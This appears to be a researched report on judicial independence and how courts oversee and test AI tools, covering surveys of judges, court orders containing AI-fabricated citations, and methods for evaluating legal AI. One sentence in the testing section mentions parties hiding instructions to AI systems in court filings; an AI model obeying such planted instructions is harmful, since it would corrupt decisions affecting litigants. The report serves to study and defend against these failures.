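# Overseeing the AI tools used by judges, auditors general and ombudsmen

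## What judicial independence protects and what may still be checked

Judicial independence is the legal protection that stops governments, legislators, litigants and fellow judges from steering how a judge decides a case. Judges now use AI tools to search case law, summarise evidence and draft text, and anyone who tests these tools or inspects their use could gain influence over judges' decisions. In Spain, a judge drafted a ruling with ChatGPT and forgot to delete the questions typed into the chatbot, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT to draft*. The disciplinary commission of Spain's judicial council then had to decide whether to impose a proposed penalty of fifteen days' suspension and a 501-euro fine or accept the prosecutors' argument that the judge had committed no disciplinary offence.

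Judges are one group of independent office-holders, public decision-makers whom a constitution or statute protects from direction by government, legislature or superiors. Others include auditors general, who lead many of the supreme audit institutions that audit government accounts, and ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies. They raise the same problem as judges, because the governments they scrutinise could gain influence over them through the software they use. AI is already shaping audits at the European Court of Auditors, according to an article in its *ECA Journal* (2026).

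### Decisional and institutional independence

This section takes its terms from two international texts. The United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary* (1985), which came out of a UN congress on crime prevention in Milan, is addressed to states. The Judicial Group on Strengthening Judicial Integrity's *The Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct* (2002) was written by judges for judges. According to the *Bangalore Principles commentary*, senior judges, mostly from common-law countries, drafted it, and judges from civil-law countries then debated the draft at The Hague. Of the two texts, only the Bangalore Principles names both an individual and an institutional aspect of independence.

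Decisional independence is the freedom of an individual judge to decide a case without pressure from anyone, including other judges. Under principle 2 of the UN text, judges must decide on the facts and the law without interference, "direct or indirect, from any quarter or for any reason". The Bangalore Principles also require judges to be independent of their colleagues in decisions they have a duty to make alone. Neither a minister nor the president of the court may therefore telephone a judge about a pending case.

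Institutional independence means that the judiciary, rather than the government or legislature, controls its own administration. Principle 14 of the UN text, for example, treats the assignment of cases to judges as an internal matter for the court. A court president can therefore assign cases without breaching the principle, but a ministry that did so would breach it even if it never spoke to the judges concerned.

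Institutional independence and decisional independence can conflict. If a chief justice orders every judge to use one drafting assistant, the judiciary is running its own affairs, as institutional independence allows, but it may also be infringing the decisional independence of judges who would rather not use the tool. Whether it does depends on the task. Booking courtrooms is part of running the court, while summarising the evidence is adjudicative, meaning that it forms part of deciding the case, and the boundary between the two is hard to enforce. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite 2025), a report by the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, gives two examples: a summary that plays down some of the evidence may lead a judge to disregard it, and a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may alter its legal meaning.

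### Checks that judges already accept

Neither text puts judges beyond review. Principle 4 of the UN text rules out "inappropriate or unwarranted" interference with the judicial process, which implies that some involvement by others is warranted. It also expressly preserves judicial review.

Appeal is the most intrusive of the accepted checks, since a higher court can overturn the decision. But appeal judges work from the judgment and the record of the case, and do not ask which ideas the judge tried and dropped. Published reasons and open hearings show the public only the finished explanation and the events in the courtroom. Conduct bodies, the commissions or councils that investigate complaints about judges' behaviour, deal with matters such as bias, discourtesy or long delay. The Basic Principles entitle the judge to a fair hearing there, and allow suspension or removal only for incapacity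 or behaviour that makes the judge unfit for office. The Bangalore Principles presuppose that such bodies exist and are themselves independent and impartial.

Budget approval is a further check. Under the UN text, states have a duty to give courts adequate resources, and whoever approves that funding can ask what a court's software cost without opening case files.

Many judges also undergo periodic appraisal, which comes closer to interfering with their independence. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, an article in favour of central control over court AI, asks whether those appraisals should now cover how skilled a judge is with AI tools and how much the judge relies on them. An appraiser could test skill with a training exercise, but to assess reliance, someone would have to look at how the judge prepares real judgments.

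The accepted checks do not cover the period between the hearing and the signed judgment. Under Principle 15, judges must keep their deliberations secret and cannot be compelled to testify about them. This deliberative secrecy protects a judge's drafts, notes and discussions from disclosure, partly because a judge needs room to entertain a bad argument before rejecting it. Judges use AI research and drafting tools during this same period, so the older checks do not settle how to oversee the tools.

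### The tools and the ways of checking them

Generative AI is software that produces text or other content on request. It usually uses a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of text which words are likely to follow which. Because such a program composes answers that are plausible but not necessarily true, it can produce fabricated citations, which are references to cases, statutes or quotations that do not exist. In October 2026 a US appeals court took a case away from a federal judge whose orders contained such citations, according to *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026). Satterthwaite notes that specialised legal research tools make fewer such errors than general chatbots, but still make them.

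A careful reader would catch many of these errors, but readers may not be careful enough because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

Evaluation means testing a tool, or a person working with it, against known answers or set criteria. For example, an evaluator can feed a hundred closed cases to a summarising tool and count what the summaries leave out, without involving any judge who has a live case. An audit checks how a tool performed once it was in use and whether people followed the rules. It usually needs some record of real work, so it comes much closer to examining what the judge does.

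### How oversight of a tool can reach the judge

Overseers can influence a judge by choosing the AI tool and its settings, by seeing the judge's work in progress, and by rewarding or penalizing the judge for what they see.

Poland has a working example of control through settings. An algorithm controlled by the executive assigns cases to judges there, and the authorities did not publish its source code. In one draw, it gave 56 cases to a single judge and few or none to others, according to Satterthwaite. A Warsaw court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the arrangement complied with EU law. According to Popotas, Advocate General Spielmann advised the Court of Justice in March 2026 that states may allocate cases by an automated random system, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. The Polish system assigns cases but does not help decide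 them. A drafting assistant would give its owner finer control, for example over which precedents appear first or how much space a summary gives to the defence.

Judicial independence can be at issue even when a government only offers its courts an AI assistant. In early 2026, Albania's prime minister offered to have an "AI legal assistant" built for judges within about a year, if they asked for one. According to Albania's answers in *Compilation of responses to the questionnaire* (2026), a survey by the Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), this is only a proposal and Albanian courts do not yet use AI. The answers add that judges have had little or no say in decisions about AI tools, and that state IT agencies or contractors would design and run any system the courts received.

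A usage log, which records who used a tool, when, what they asked and what it answered, can show a judge's work in progress and expose more than a draft does. A request for the best arguments for acquittal looks like a leaning, even if the judge asked for the opposite the next day. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* reports that judges in the Australian state of Victoria have worried about the privacy and reputational risks if their AI searches and prompts become known. A log can affect a judge's work even if nobody issues an instruction, because a judge who expects a superior or a journalist to read it may stop asking awkward questions.

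Rewards and penalties can also push judges to follow AI tools. Satterthwaite, drawing on research into Chinese courts, describes AI tools there that monitor and evaluate judges' decisions. Their stated aim is standardisation, but they give judges an incentive to conform to the model's output. Satterthwaite also cites a warning by the UN Secretary-General that judges could face reprisals for departing from a tool's recommendation. Penalties can distort decisions unintentionally too. Popotas argues that the threat of liability may push judges towards accepting the AI's recommendations, presumably because a judge who makes an error by following an approved tool has an easier defence than one who makes an error by overriding it.

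The Spanish proceedings are a milder case, because the judges' own council runs them and the evidence was in the ruling, not in a log. Still, the proposed penalty depended on a visible trace, and a judge who had used ChatGPT in the same way but deleted the questions from the ruling would probably have faced no penalty.

### What an unchecked tool can do

Suppose, then, that nobody inspects the tool at all. The judge is free of inspectors and remains exposed to whoever built it.

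Because few technology companies sell these tools, a court can become locked in to one supplier, which can invoke trade secrets when judges ask how the product was trained. If a ministry supplies the tool, the government shapes the software that summarises its own arguments when it is a party in court. A tool can also be biased without anyone intending it. Satterthwaite fears that commercial products favour the most common approach to a problem, when justice sometimes requires a different one, and that software that looks neutral could accidentally introduce a theory of punishment into a legal system. The best-known example of built-in bias is COMPAS, an older kind of tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which the report cites, found that COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to wrongly place Black defendants in a higher-risk group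 as white defendants.

A bias in an AI tool that a whole judiciary uses would do more harm than one judge's quirks. Those quirks affect only that judge's cases, and appeals exist to correct them. A biased tool would push many decisions in the same direction, and appeal judges who worked with the same tool might not notice.

Satterthwaite calls the usual assurance that judges check everything before signing "the myth of verification", because a judge cannot look inside the model to see whether flawed data shaped an answer. Redoing the tool's work by hand also uses up the time the tool was supposed to save, though this objection is weaker for a citation, which a clerk can look up in minutes, than for a summary of ten thousand pages. In *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from the Spanish judges' association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia (Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano,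 2026), Piñeiro Vilas proposes adding "cognitive independence" to the classical idea of independence. The term means a judge's effective capacity to form their own view, which a judge could lack even without interference from ministers.

The words "from any quarter" in the UN text therefore cover the software company as well as the inspector.

### Who should choose and check the tools

Popotas rejects the argument that judicial discretion should extend to the choice of AI tools. If judges pick their own, two identical cases may come out differently, confidential material may leave the court, and nobody will have tested the products for bias. The argument for individual choice is that judges already have wide discretion over how they research precedents and weigh evidence. Choosing a research tool seems similar, since nobody approves the books judges use. Individual choice also gives a government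 no central system to capture.

Many judges have been left without guidelines on AI. In a 2023 UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44 per cent of judges and other court professionals had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent of respondents said that their organisation had issued guidelines. The Supreme Court of Victoria told the Victorian Law Reform Commission that it had no plans to issue AI guidelines to judges and expected to deal with many of the issues case by case, under procedural fairness and other common-law principles.

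A larger group wants the judiciary to govern itself collectively. Satterthwaite recommends that judges decide whether courts use AI and which tools they use, after pilots and consultation with technologists, lawyers and the public. The judges of England and Wales do this. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on its website since October 2026, gives their own account of how they use, govern and review AI. Popotas would go further and give the authorities exclusive control, with central purchasing, testing for bias and accuracy, uniform training and regular audits.

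That article also counts ministries of justice among the authorities that should have exclusive control, which contradicts its later claim that neither the executive nor private vendors may control judges' tools. Even without a ministry, collective control gives power to senior judges, and decisional independence also protects judges from their senior colleagues. In a country where the government has already captured the leadership of the courts, collective control would give the government control of the tools too.

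The third view gives outside bodies a role in oversight. Few judges can test a language model, and a judiciary that selects, buys and audits its own system is assessing its own choice. Even advocates of judicial control support some outside role. Popotas wants public oversight and input from the legislature when courts adopt AI, and Satterthwaite wants key information about court systems made public so that litigants can challenge them and civil society can monitor them. The objection, as in the Polish case, is that outsiders with access to the system may misuse it.

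The strength of that objection depends on what the outsider can see and do. A laboratory that tests a summarising tool on closed cases and publishes the error rate gains no power over judges, as long as courts remain free to ignore the result. A ministry that reads logs of how judges use the tool gains a good deal of power over them. Audits are harder to classify, because nobody can find out how a tool performs in real cases without seeing some of the work judges do with it.

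## How AI errors have entered court decisions

### How many judges use AI

Of the 112 US federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025, 69 had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. For the survey, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) listed 1,738 serving judges and wrote to 502 of them, chosen at random from four groups: bankruptcy judges, magistrate judges (who handle preliminary matters and smaller cases), district judges (who run trials) and appeals judges. They chose about 29 per cent of each group. Linna believes this was the first time such questions had been put to a random sample of federal judges, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, an article from the researchers' university.

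Most of the judges who used AI did so only occasionally. Of all the judges who replied, 5.4 per cent used a tool daily, 17 per cent weekly, 19.6 per cent monthly and 19.6 per cent rarely, while 38.4 per cent had never used any of the twelve products on the researchers' list. The most widely used product was the AI research feature of Westlaw, a large legal database, which 38.4 per cent had tried, followed by ChatGPT at 28.6 per cent. Bankruptcy judges used AI most often, with 32.2 per cent using it at least weekly, compared with 13.9 per cent of district judges.

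Judges mostly used the tools to find and read material. Of the 110 judges who answered this question, 30 per cent used AI for legal research and 15.5 per cent used it to review documents, for instance by asking it questions about a long filing. Only two had AI draft orders, opinions or other documents for the case file, and three had it edit such documents. Five said that AI informed their decisions, and two ticked "make decisions".

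The judges thought their staff used AI slightly more than they did themselves. Of the judges, 39.8 per cent reported that others in their chambers (their law clerks, assistants and interns) used it for legal research. The real figure may be higher, because several judges did not know what their staff did. One judge described how a clerk finished a memo and then, as an experiment, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

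The judges' reports of their own AI use are not fully reliable either. Fifteen judges named a tool they used at work, including three who used one weekly, but ticked "I don't use AI in my work" when later asked about tasks. The share of judges who use AI is 62 per cent based on the first question and 49 per cent based on the second. Jaitley and colleagues attribute the gap to oversights or infrequent use. They also chose not to define AI, so a judge who doesn't think of Westlaw as AI could have given both answers in good faith.

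Chambers have no common policy on AI. A third of judges permit their staff to use it (25.9 per cent) or permit and encourage it (7.4 per cent). Another 17.6 per cent discourage it without forbidding it, 20.4 per cent forbid it, and 24.1 per cent have no official policy. Chambers that report different policies may still follow nearly the same rule. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks do legal research with Westlaw's AI, while another who permits AI bars it from generating the content of orders, according to answers quoted by LawNext, a legal technology news site. Training is also uneven, with 45.5 per cent of judges saying that court administrators had not provided any and 15.7 per cent unsure.

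With only 112 replies, chance alone could move the results by about nine percentage points. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of replies. The margin is widest when p is one half, and for 112 replies it is then 9.3 points. Because the replies come from a population of only 1,738, statisticians multiply this by √((1,738 − 112)/(1,738 − 1)), or about 0.97, which reduces it to 9.0. If the 112 were a random sample, the share of all federal judges who have used AI would probably lie between 53 and 70 per cent. Only six appeals judges replied, and for them the researchers calculate a margin of 39 points.

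Non-response may matter more than any of this. Jaitley and colleagues selected 502 judges at random, but only 112 chose to reply, and the formula cannot show how the other 390 would have answered. If none of the 390 had ever used AI, the share among all 502 would be 14 per cent, and if all of them had, it would be 91 per cent. Neither extreme is plausible, but even a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would make the survey result misleading. If non-respondents used AI at half the rate of respondents, the share would be about 38 per cent, far outside the margin of error.

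Nobody knows whether the survey overstates or understates judges' use of AI. Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. Others may have preferred not to disclose their use because the form asked for an email address, although the researchers promised confidentiality. The invitation also arrived six weeks after two federal judges admitted in writing that their staff had used AI on orders full of errors.

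The results of other surveys depend just as heavily on who answers. The National Center for State Courts found that every judge in a group of state and federal judges known as early adopters used generative AI, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. UNESCO's 2023 survey mixed judges with other court professionals. The federal survey is a better guide to ordinary judges than either, but it covers only one country and is now a year old.

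### Drafts by court staff

On 22 July 2025, lawyers in two unrelated federal cases each pointed out strange errors in the judge's decision. Both judges took their decisions down the next day.

The first was Judge Henry Wingate of the federal district court in southern Mississippi. On 20 July he issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term block, against a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Three months later, Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. The clerk wanted to pull together public information from the docket, the court's official list of filings and orders in a case. Drafts in Wingate's chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool,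 but someone posted this early draft on the docket before any of those checks.

Much of what the order said about the case was invented. It named as plaintiffs 11 people and organisations that had never been parties, including the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. It listed two officials as defendants in roles they had not been sued in. It presented four phrases, including "institutional bias", as quotations from the statute, but none of them appears there. It cited declarations by four people whom the appeals judges later could not find anywhere in the record, and it stated without evidence that the law had already led three institutions to cancel programmes. Robinson takes this list from the appeals court's ruling.

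Most of these errors were about the dispute itself. A clerk who looked up every precedent in Westlaw would have missed them. To find an invented plaintiff, for example, the clerk would have to check the names in the decision against the complaint.

The state's lawyers noticed the problems and asked Wingate to clarify the order, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not object. In July, the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported that he had filed a replacement on the 23rd with the original date of 20 July, and that the first version had disappeared from the public docket. The state then asked him to post both versions to keep the docket complete. Wingate refused on 1 August and attributed the problems to "clerical errors", according to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*.

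In his October letter, he defended removing the flawed order, saying that people, including litigants without a lawyer, might otherwise cite it in future cases. He added that a docket entry noted the replacement and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm facts rather than a mistake in the core legal reasoning. The appeals judges were less satisfied, noting that he had replaced the order without explanation and that they could read the original only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

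The corrected order still contained one error, a citation to *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 federal appeals court decision, with volume and page numbers. Reporters at the news site Mississippi Today searched for the case in July 2025 and could not find it. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that took the dispute away from Wingate in October 2026, confirmed that the case does not exist.

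Wingate's explanation that a draft was posted by mistake accounts for the first order, but the citation of *Cousins*, a nonexistent case, in the second is harder to explain. By then he knew that the text was unreliable and had good reason to have it checked. Either the second order also went out without the usual review, or the review missed the error. His letter does not mention *Cousins*.

He has since had a second law clerk independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff now print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule would have exposed *Cousins* immediately because staff would not have found the case on Westlaw. It would not have caught the error about the 11 plaintiffs, which the second clerk would have had to find by comparing the draft with the docket.

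The other judge was Julien Neals of the federal district court in New Jersey. On 30 June 2025 he had refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which shareholders accuse CorMedix, a drug company, of misleading them about one of its products. Neals (2025) wrote in a letter to the same official that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals's chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but staff and interns knew of the ban only by word of mouth. The student's law school banned it too. As in Mississippi, an early draft reached the docket without the normal review and citation check.

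The errors in the CorMedix opinion were harder to spot, because many of the cited cases are real. The company's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, listed them in a letter, which ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* describes. Neals's opinion said that the judges in three cases had let shareholders' claims proceed, when they had dismissed them. It also gave the wrong court and year for one of the three. Five quotations did not appear in the decisions the opinion cited for them. Two more were presented as statements by the defendants, including one in which the chief executive announced that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". That invented statement amounted to false evidence, because the lawsuit was about what the company had told its investors.

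Lichtman did not ask Neals to reconsider the ruling, and his letter did not mention AI. Neals withdrew the opinion 23 days after issuing it. In that time, lawyers for shareholders in a different case had submitted it to another court as authority. They agreed to withdraw the submission only after their opponents pointed out some of the errors.

Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. The second refusal doesn't show whether the false material affected the original ruling. All three misreported cases had favoured the side that won, and a judge who has already published a conclusion may find it hard to look at the question afresh.

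Neals left a clearer public record than Wingate did. The docket shows that he removed the June opinion. A footnote in the final opinion says that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but it does not mention the intern or ChatGPT. Both judges disclosed the use of AI only in October, after a senator had asked about it. Neals has since put his ban in writing and tightened the review of drafts.

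The two letters are dated one day apart and share several sentences almost word for word, including the statement that the opinion "was a draft that should have never been docketed". Neither judge explains how the draft reached the docket. Both present the incident as a lapse in a sound procedure. That may be right, but outsiders have only the judges' word for how well the procedure worked before.

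Both letters also mention in a footnote that the citation-checking software contains AI. Neals distinguishes using generative AI to write text from using research products that now unavoidably contain some AI. The distinction is sensible, but an intern would need it explained, and a spoken ban on "AI" would not explain it.

### Orders drafted by a party's lawyer

A judge can sign an order containing a fabricated citation even if no one in chambers used a chatbot. Busy American trial judges often announce a decision and have a lawyer for one of the parties draft a proposed order, which the judge then edits or signs. If the lawyer used AI carelessly, the draft will contain the AI's errors.

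False citations entered the case of Hannah Payne, whom a Georgia court had sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. When Payne asked for a new trial, Deborah Leslie, the prosecutor handling the request, used AI software to write her briefs opposing it and a proposed order refusing it, and did not verify the citations. On 12 September 2025 the trial judge refused the request in an order that adopted much of Leslie's text, according to Reuters' *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026). The judge shortened the draft from 37 pages to 33, but a comparison in Law&Crime's *'Citations to cases that don't exist'* found that both versions contained the same number of citations.

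Payne's lawyer missed the errors and apologised in court, explaining that he does not always read every case his opponents cite. The justices of the Georgia Supreme Court found them while preparing to hear her appeal, six months after the trial judge had signed the order. At the hearing in March 2026, the chief justice listed at least five cases that do not exist and five more that do not support the point at issue. Leslie first replied that somebody had revised her order. The chief justice pointed out that the nonexistent cases were also in Leslie's earlier brief. Within nine days, Leslie admitted in an affidavit that the AI software had produced them.

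The justices had asked about nine citations. Leslie admitted to twelve more in her briefs, at least one of which was also in the judge's order, and the justices then found another that both she and the trial judge had used. By the time of the final ruling (*Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, available on FindLaw), the signed order was known to contain at least eleven false or misattributed citations. The state's highest court had not found them all at the first attempt, even though it was looking specifically for such errors.

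On 5 May 2026 the justices cancelled the order and told the trial judge to issue a new one, which neither side's lawyers may draft. They also barred Leslie from appearing before them for six months. They did not decide whether Payne deserves a new trial, and cannot do so until the trial judge issues the new order.

A San Diego dispute over a dog shows how an invented case can gain authority as people repeat it. Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Munoz, former partners, disagreed about whether Torres could share custody of the dog, Kyra. A friend sent Munoz a Reddit article in which a blogger described *Marriage of Twigg* as a landmark California decision on custody. No such decision exists, and the reference given for it leads to a criminal case. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a sworn declaration. Her lawyer, who was also her cousin, cited it in a letter to the other side, along with a second false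 reference, *Marriage of Teegarden*.

After a hearing in September 2024, the court commissioner acting as judge ruled against Torres and told Torres's lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer included the two fake cases, and the commissioner signed the order. Munoz's lawyer then cited both cases to the appeals court. When Torres finally objected that they were invented, Munoz's lawyer insisted they were genuine and supplied a decision date and two more law-report references for *Twigg*, all of them also false. She later explained that she had trusted the citations because they appeared in the trial court's official record.

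This history comes from the California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Joan Pablo Torres Campos* (2026). James Mixon, a managing attorney at another division of that court, calls the process "citation laundering" in an article of the same name (Mixon, 2026). AI's role is less certain here than in the Payne case. The judges did not establish how *Twigg* got into the Reddit article. Munoz's lawyer conceded only that she had used AI among other online tools and might have obtained false details from it.

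The California appeals judges held that a judge who relies on fictional cases abuses their discretion, even if real cases could have supported the same result. They nevertheless left the order in force because Torres's lawyer had drafted it and raised no objection at the time. They fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026). A Georgia appeals court was stricter in 2025. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, which the California judges cite, it held that fake citations made a trial court's order defective on its face and required reversal.

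Another California case is more worrying because the trial judge was warned. A mother in Fresno asked for a restraining order to protect her son from his father. The father's lawyer filed a closing brief that cited a nonexistent decision, *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, supposedly from 2005. The mother's lawyer promptly told the judge that the case did not exist and that the brief also misstated the statute. The judge ruled for the father anyway and copied the passage from the father's brief, changing the mother's first name to "Mother" but keeping a missing space after a section sign. The California Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) and ordered that a different judge take over.

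The misstatement of the statute probably mattered more than the fake case. California law lists four kinds of conduct, any one of which counts as abuse. The copied passage presented one of them, making a person fear imminent serious injury, as a requirement. A parent who could prove that a child had been hit might therefore lose for not also proving that the child feared imminent serious injury. The appeals judges did not say that AI had produced the brief, and a careless lawyer could have written it without AI. Either way, a judge who pastes a party's text into a decision adopts any errors in it.

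### Who found the errors, and what would have caught them

| Decision | Who noticed | When | Check that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, first order | The state's lawyers | After 2 days | Comparing names and quotations with the court file and the statute |
| Mississippi, corrected order | Reporters | Within about a week | Looking up the cited case |
| CorMedix | The company's lawyer | After 22 days | Reading the cited decisions |
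| Payne | The Georgia Supreme Court | After 6 months | Looking up the cited cases and reading those that exist |
| San Diego dog custody | The losing party | About a year after the hearing | Looking up two cases before signing |
| Fresno restraining order | The mother's lawyer | Before the ruling | Reading her reply |

None of the judges who issued these decisions found the errors first. In most cases they were found by the side that had lost or was about to lose, which had a motive to read closely and a lawyer to do it. This safeguard is fragile, since Payne's lawyer overlooked the errors, many people in family courts have no lawyer, and the winning side has little reason to look for flaws in a decision it likes. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* advises litigants to check every adverse decision for invented material because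 this costs less than an appeal. That is good advice for litigants who can afford a lawyer, but it leaves the injured party to check the court's work.

The simplest check is to look up each citation to see whether the case exists, and software can do much of this. This check would have caught *Cousins*, *Twigg* and *Enrique M.*, but it would have missed the wrong outcomes given for the three CorMedix precedents, or at least for the two whose court and year were right. Finding those errors required someone to read the cases. Specialised legal products do not remove the need for this reading because, as Jaitley and colleagues note, their suppliers find it harder to prevent wrong summaries of real cases than fake cases. Checking the Mississippi plaintiffs required a third step, comparing the decision with the case file.

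A judge needs all three more when signing a party's draft than a clerk's, because the party's lawyer wants to win. The Georgia justices urged trial judges to review proposed orders on the assumption that AI may have helped write them. The judge in Fresno did not have to assume this, because a lawyer had already done the checking and sent the judge the result.

The known cases are the easiest to detect. Anyone with a legal database can discover that a precedent does not exist, and any reader could see the questions that the Spanish judge forgot to delete. An omission from a summary leaves no such trace. One judge in the federal survey had heard from a colleague that an AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Someone who had sat through the trial would notice an extra witness. If the summary had left out a real one, the judge might have had no reason to go back to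 the transcript, and the losing party would see only a decision that gave that witness little weight.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases, because they include only the faulty decisions that somebody found and made public. A rate also requires the number of decisions that judges, clerks or lawyers prepared with AI, which nobody records. The administrative office of the US federal courts told the Senate that it had heard of judges taking action over suspected AI use in court filings but did not track such incidents nationally. Clerks and lawyers also misquoted cases long before chatbots existed, and nobody can calculate how many errors AI has added without knowing how often that happened.

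## Testing a tool before judges use it

A court can measure an AI tool's error rate by testing the tool before adopting it. Nobody can calculate this rate from published mistakes, because they leave out the correct answers. The tests use closed or invented cases, so nobody watches a judge at work, and no other form of oversight is less intrusive. The results cover only the tool, however, and experiments with judges are needed to find out how a busy judge treats its answers.

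### Building the test

The tester starts by defining a specific task. "Helping judges with research" is too vague to test, but finding the appeal decisions on a point of tenancy law and stating what each one decided is specific enough. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice, tell courts to identify the need first and to use generative AI only if other solutions fall short. A pass applies only to the task tested, so a tool that passes on tenancy research may still summarise testimony badly.

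The court next needs a test set, a collection of questions or case files with known answers. Files from closed cases have the size and disorder of real litigation. An article in Judicature, a journal published at Duke University, describes trying generative AI on a challenge to a Texas election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. But a language model may have learned the published outcome of a closed case during training, and recall it instead of working it out. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, checked for this by hiding case names and citations, and found that the models had learned much of the case law but did not depend on having learned it. Invented cases avoid this problem and let the tester include a specific difficulty, but they are usually tidier than real ones. A court probably needs both kinds. CEPEJ warns that parties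 may hide instructions to AI systems in their filings, so a court should also have a security specialist test whether the tool resists them.

Experts then mark the answers, ideally without knowing which product generated them, but they won't always agree. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) had another marker grade 48 answers independently, and the new grades matched the original ones 85.4 per cent of the time. The researchers regard that as substantial agreement, and for legal questions it is, but a court shouldn't choose one product over another on the basis of a three-point difference in scores.

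The answer key may be wrong too. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), Afane, Hariri and colleagues tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law. Their key came from a compilation that federal lawyers spend more than six months preparing. In 181 answers, one tool reported a legal provision where the key had none. The tool was right in 135 of them, and the lawyers had missed the provision. Markers therefore need permission to overrule the key and time to check the law when they do.

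A second AI model could do the marking much more cheaply, but it might favour products from its own maker. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of how AI systems treat controversies about the companies that built them, checked its own AI markers for this bias and found no significant favouritism for any of seven companies. That is mildly reassuring about this bias, but it doesn't show that a model can mark legal answers. Magesh and colleagues marked everything by hand because they did not trust AI to judge whether an answer followed legal authority.

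### Whether a cited case exists and supports the point

The simplest measure is the share of citations that lead to a real case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the responses. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if the reference belonged to a case with a different name. The share of false citations fell from about 25 per cent for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 per cent for the best model of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

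*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) argues that the false-citation rates researchers report depend on how complete their reference database is. Liu and colleagues saw this effect when they used AI models to check citations, including 132 genuine ones that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of US decisions, had failed to find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9 per cent of these as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25 per cent. A tester should treat a case missing from the database as unresolved until a law librarian has searched other sources.

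A citation can be wrong even when the case exists. Liu and colleagues list four faults besides invented cases: a real reference attached to another case's name, a wrong page number, an altered quotation, and a misstated holding (the point of law that a court decided). *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds a test of whether the authority supports the claim for this court, at this date and at this stage of the proceedings. An overruled precedent fails this test even when a lookup confirms every detail of the citation.

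Magesh and colleagues mark each answer twice. An answer is correct if what it says about the law is true, and grounded if the cited sources support it. A tool that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, but cites a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. The distinction matters when a court assesses a vendor's claims. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues found this true only in the narrow sense that the links led to real documents.

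Tests usually include the right answer among the options, but in practice there may be no authority for what a judge wants to say. Demir took 5,314 questions in which a model must pick the holding that a court attributed to a cited case. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of six generative models, got 88.2 per cent right. Demir then removed the correct holding from 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these" to all of them. In those 1,670, Gemini still picked a wrong holding 37.8 per cent of the time, and the worst model did so 85.6 per cent. These were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so a court's own product might do better. The design is still worth copying, because a tool can raise an ordinary accuracy score by guessing.

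A cautious tool can miss right answers. Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong holding in only 30.1 per cent of the questions without a right answer. But it also chose "none of these" in 26.2 per cent of the questions that had one, compared with under 8 per cent for every generative model. A judge would have to research those questions by hand.

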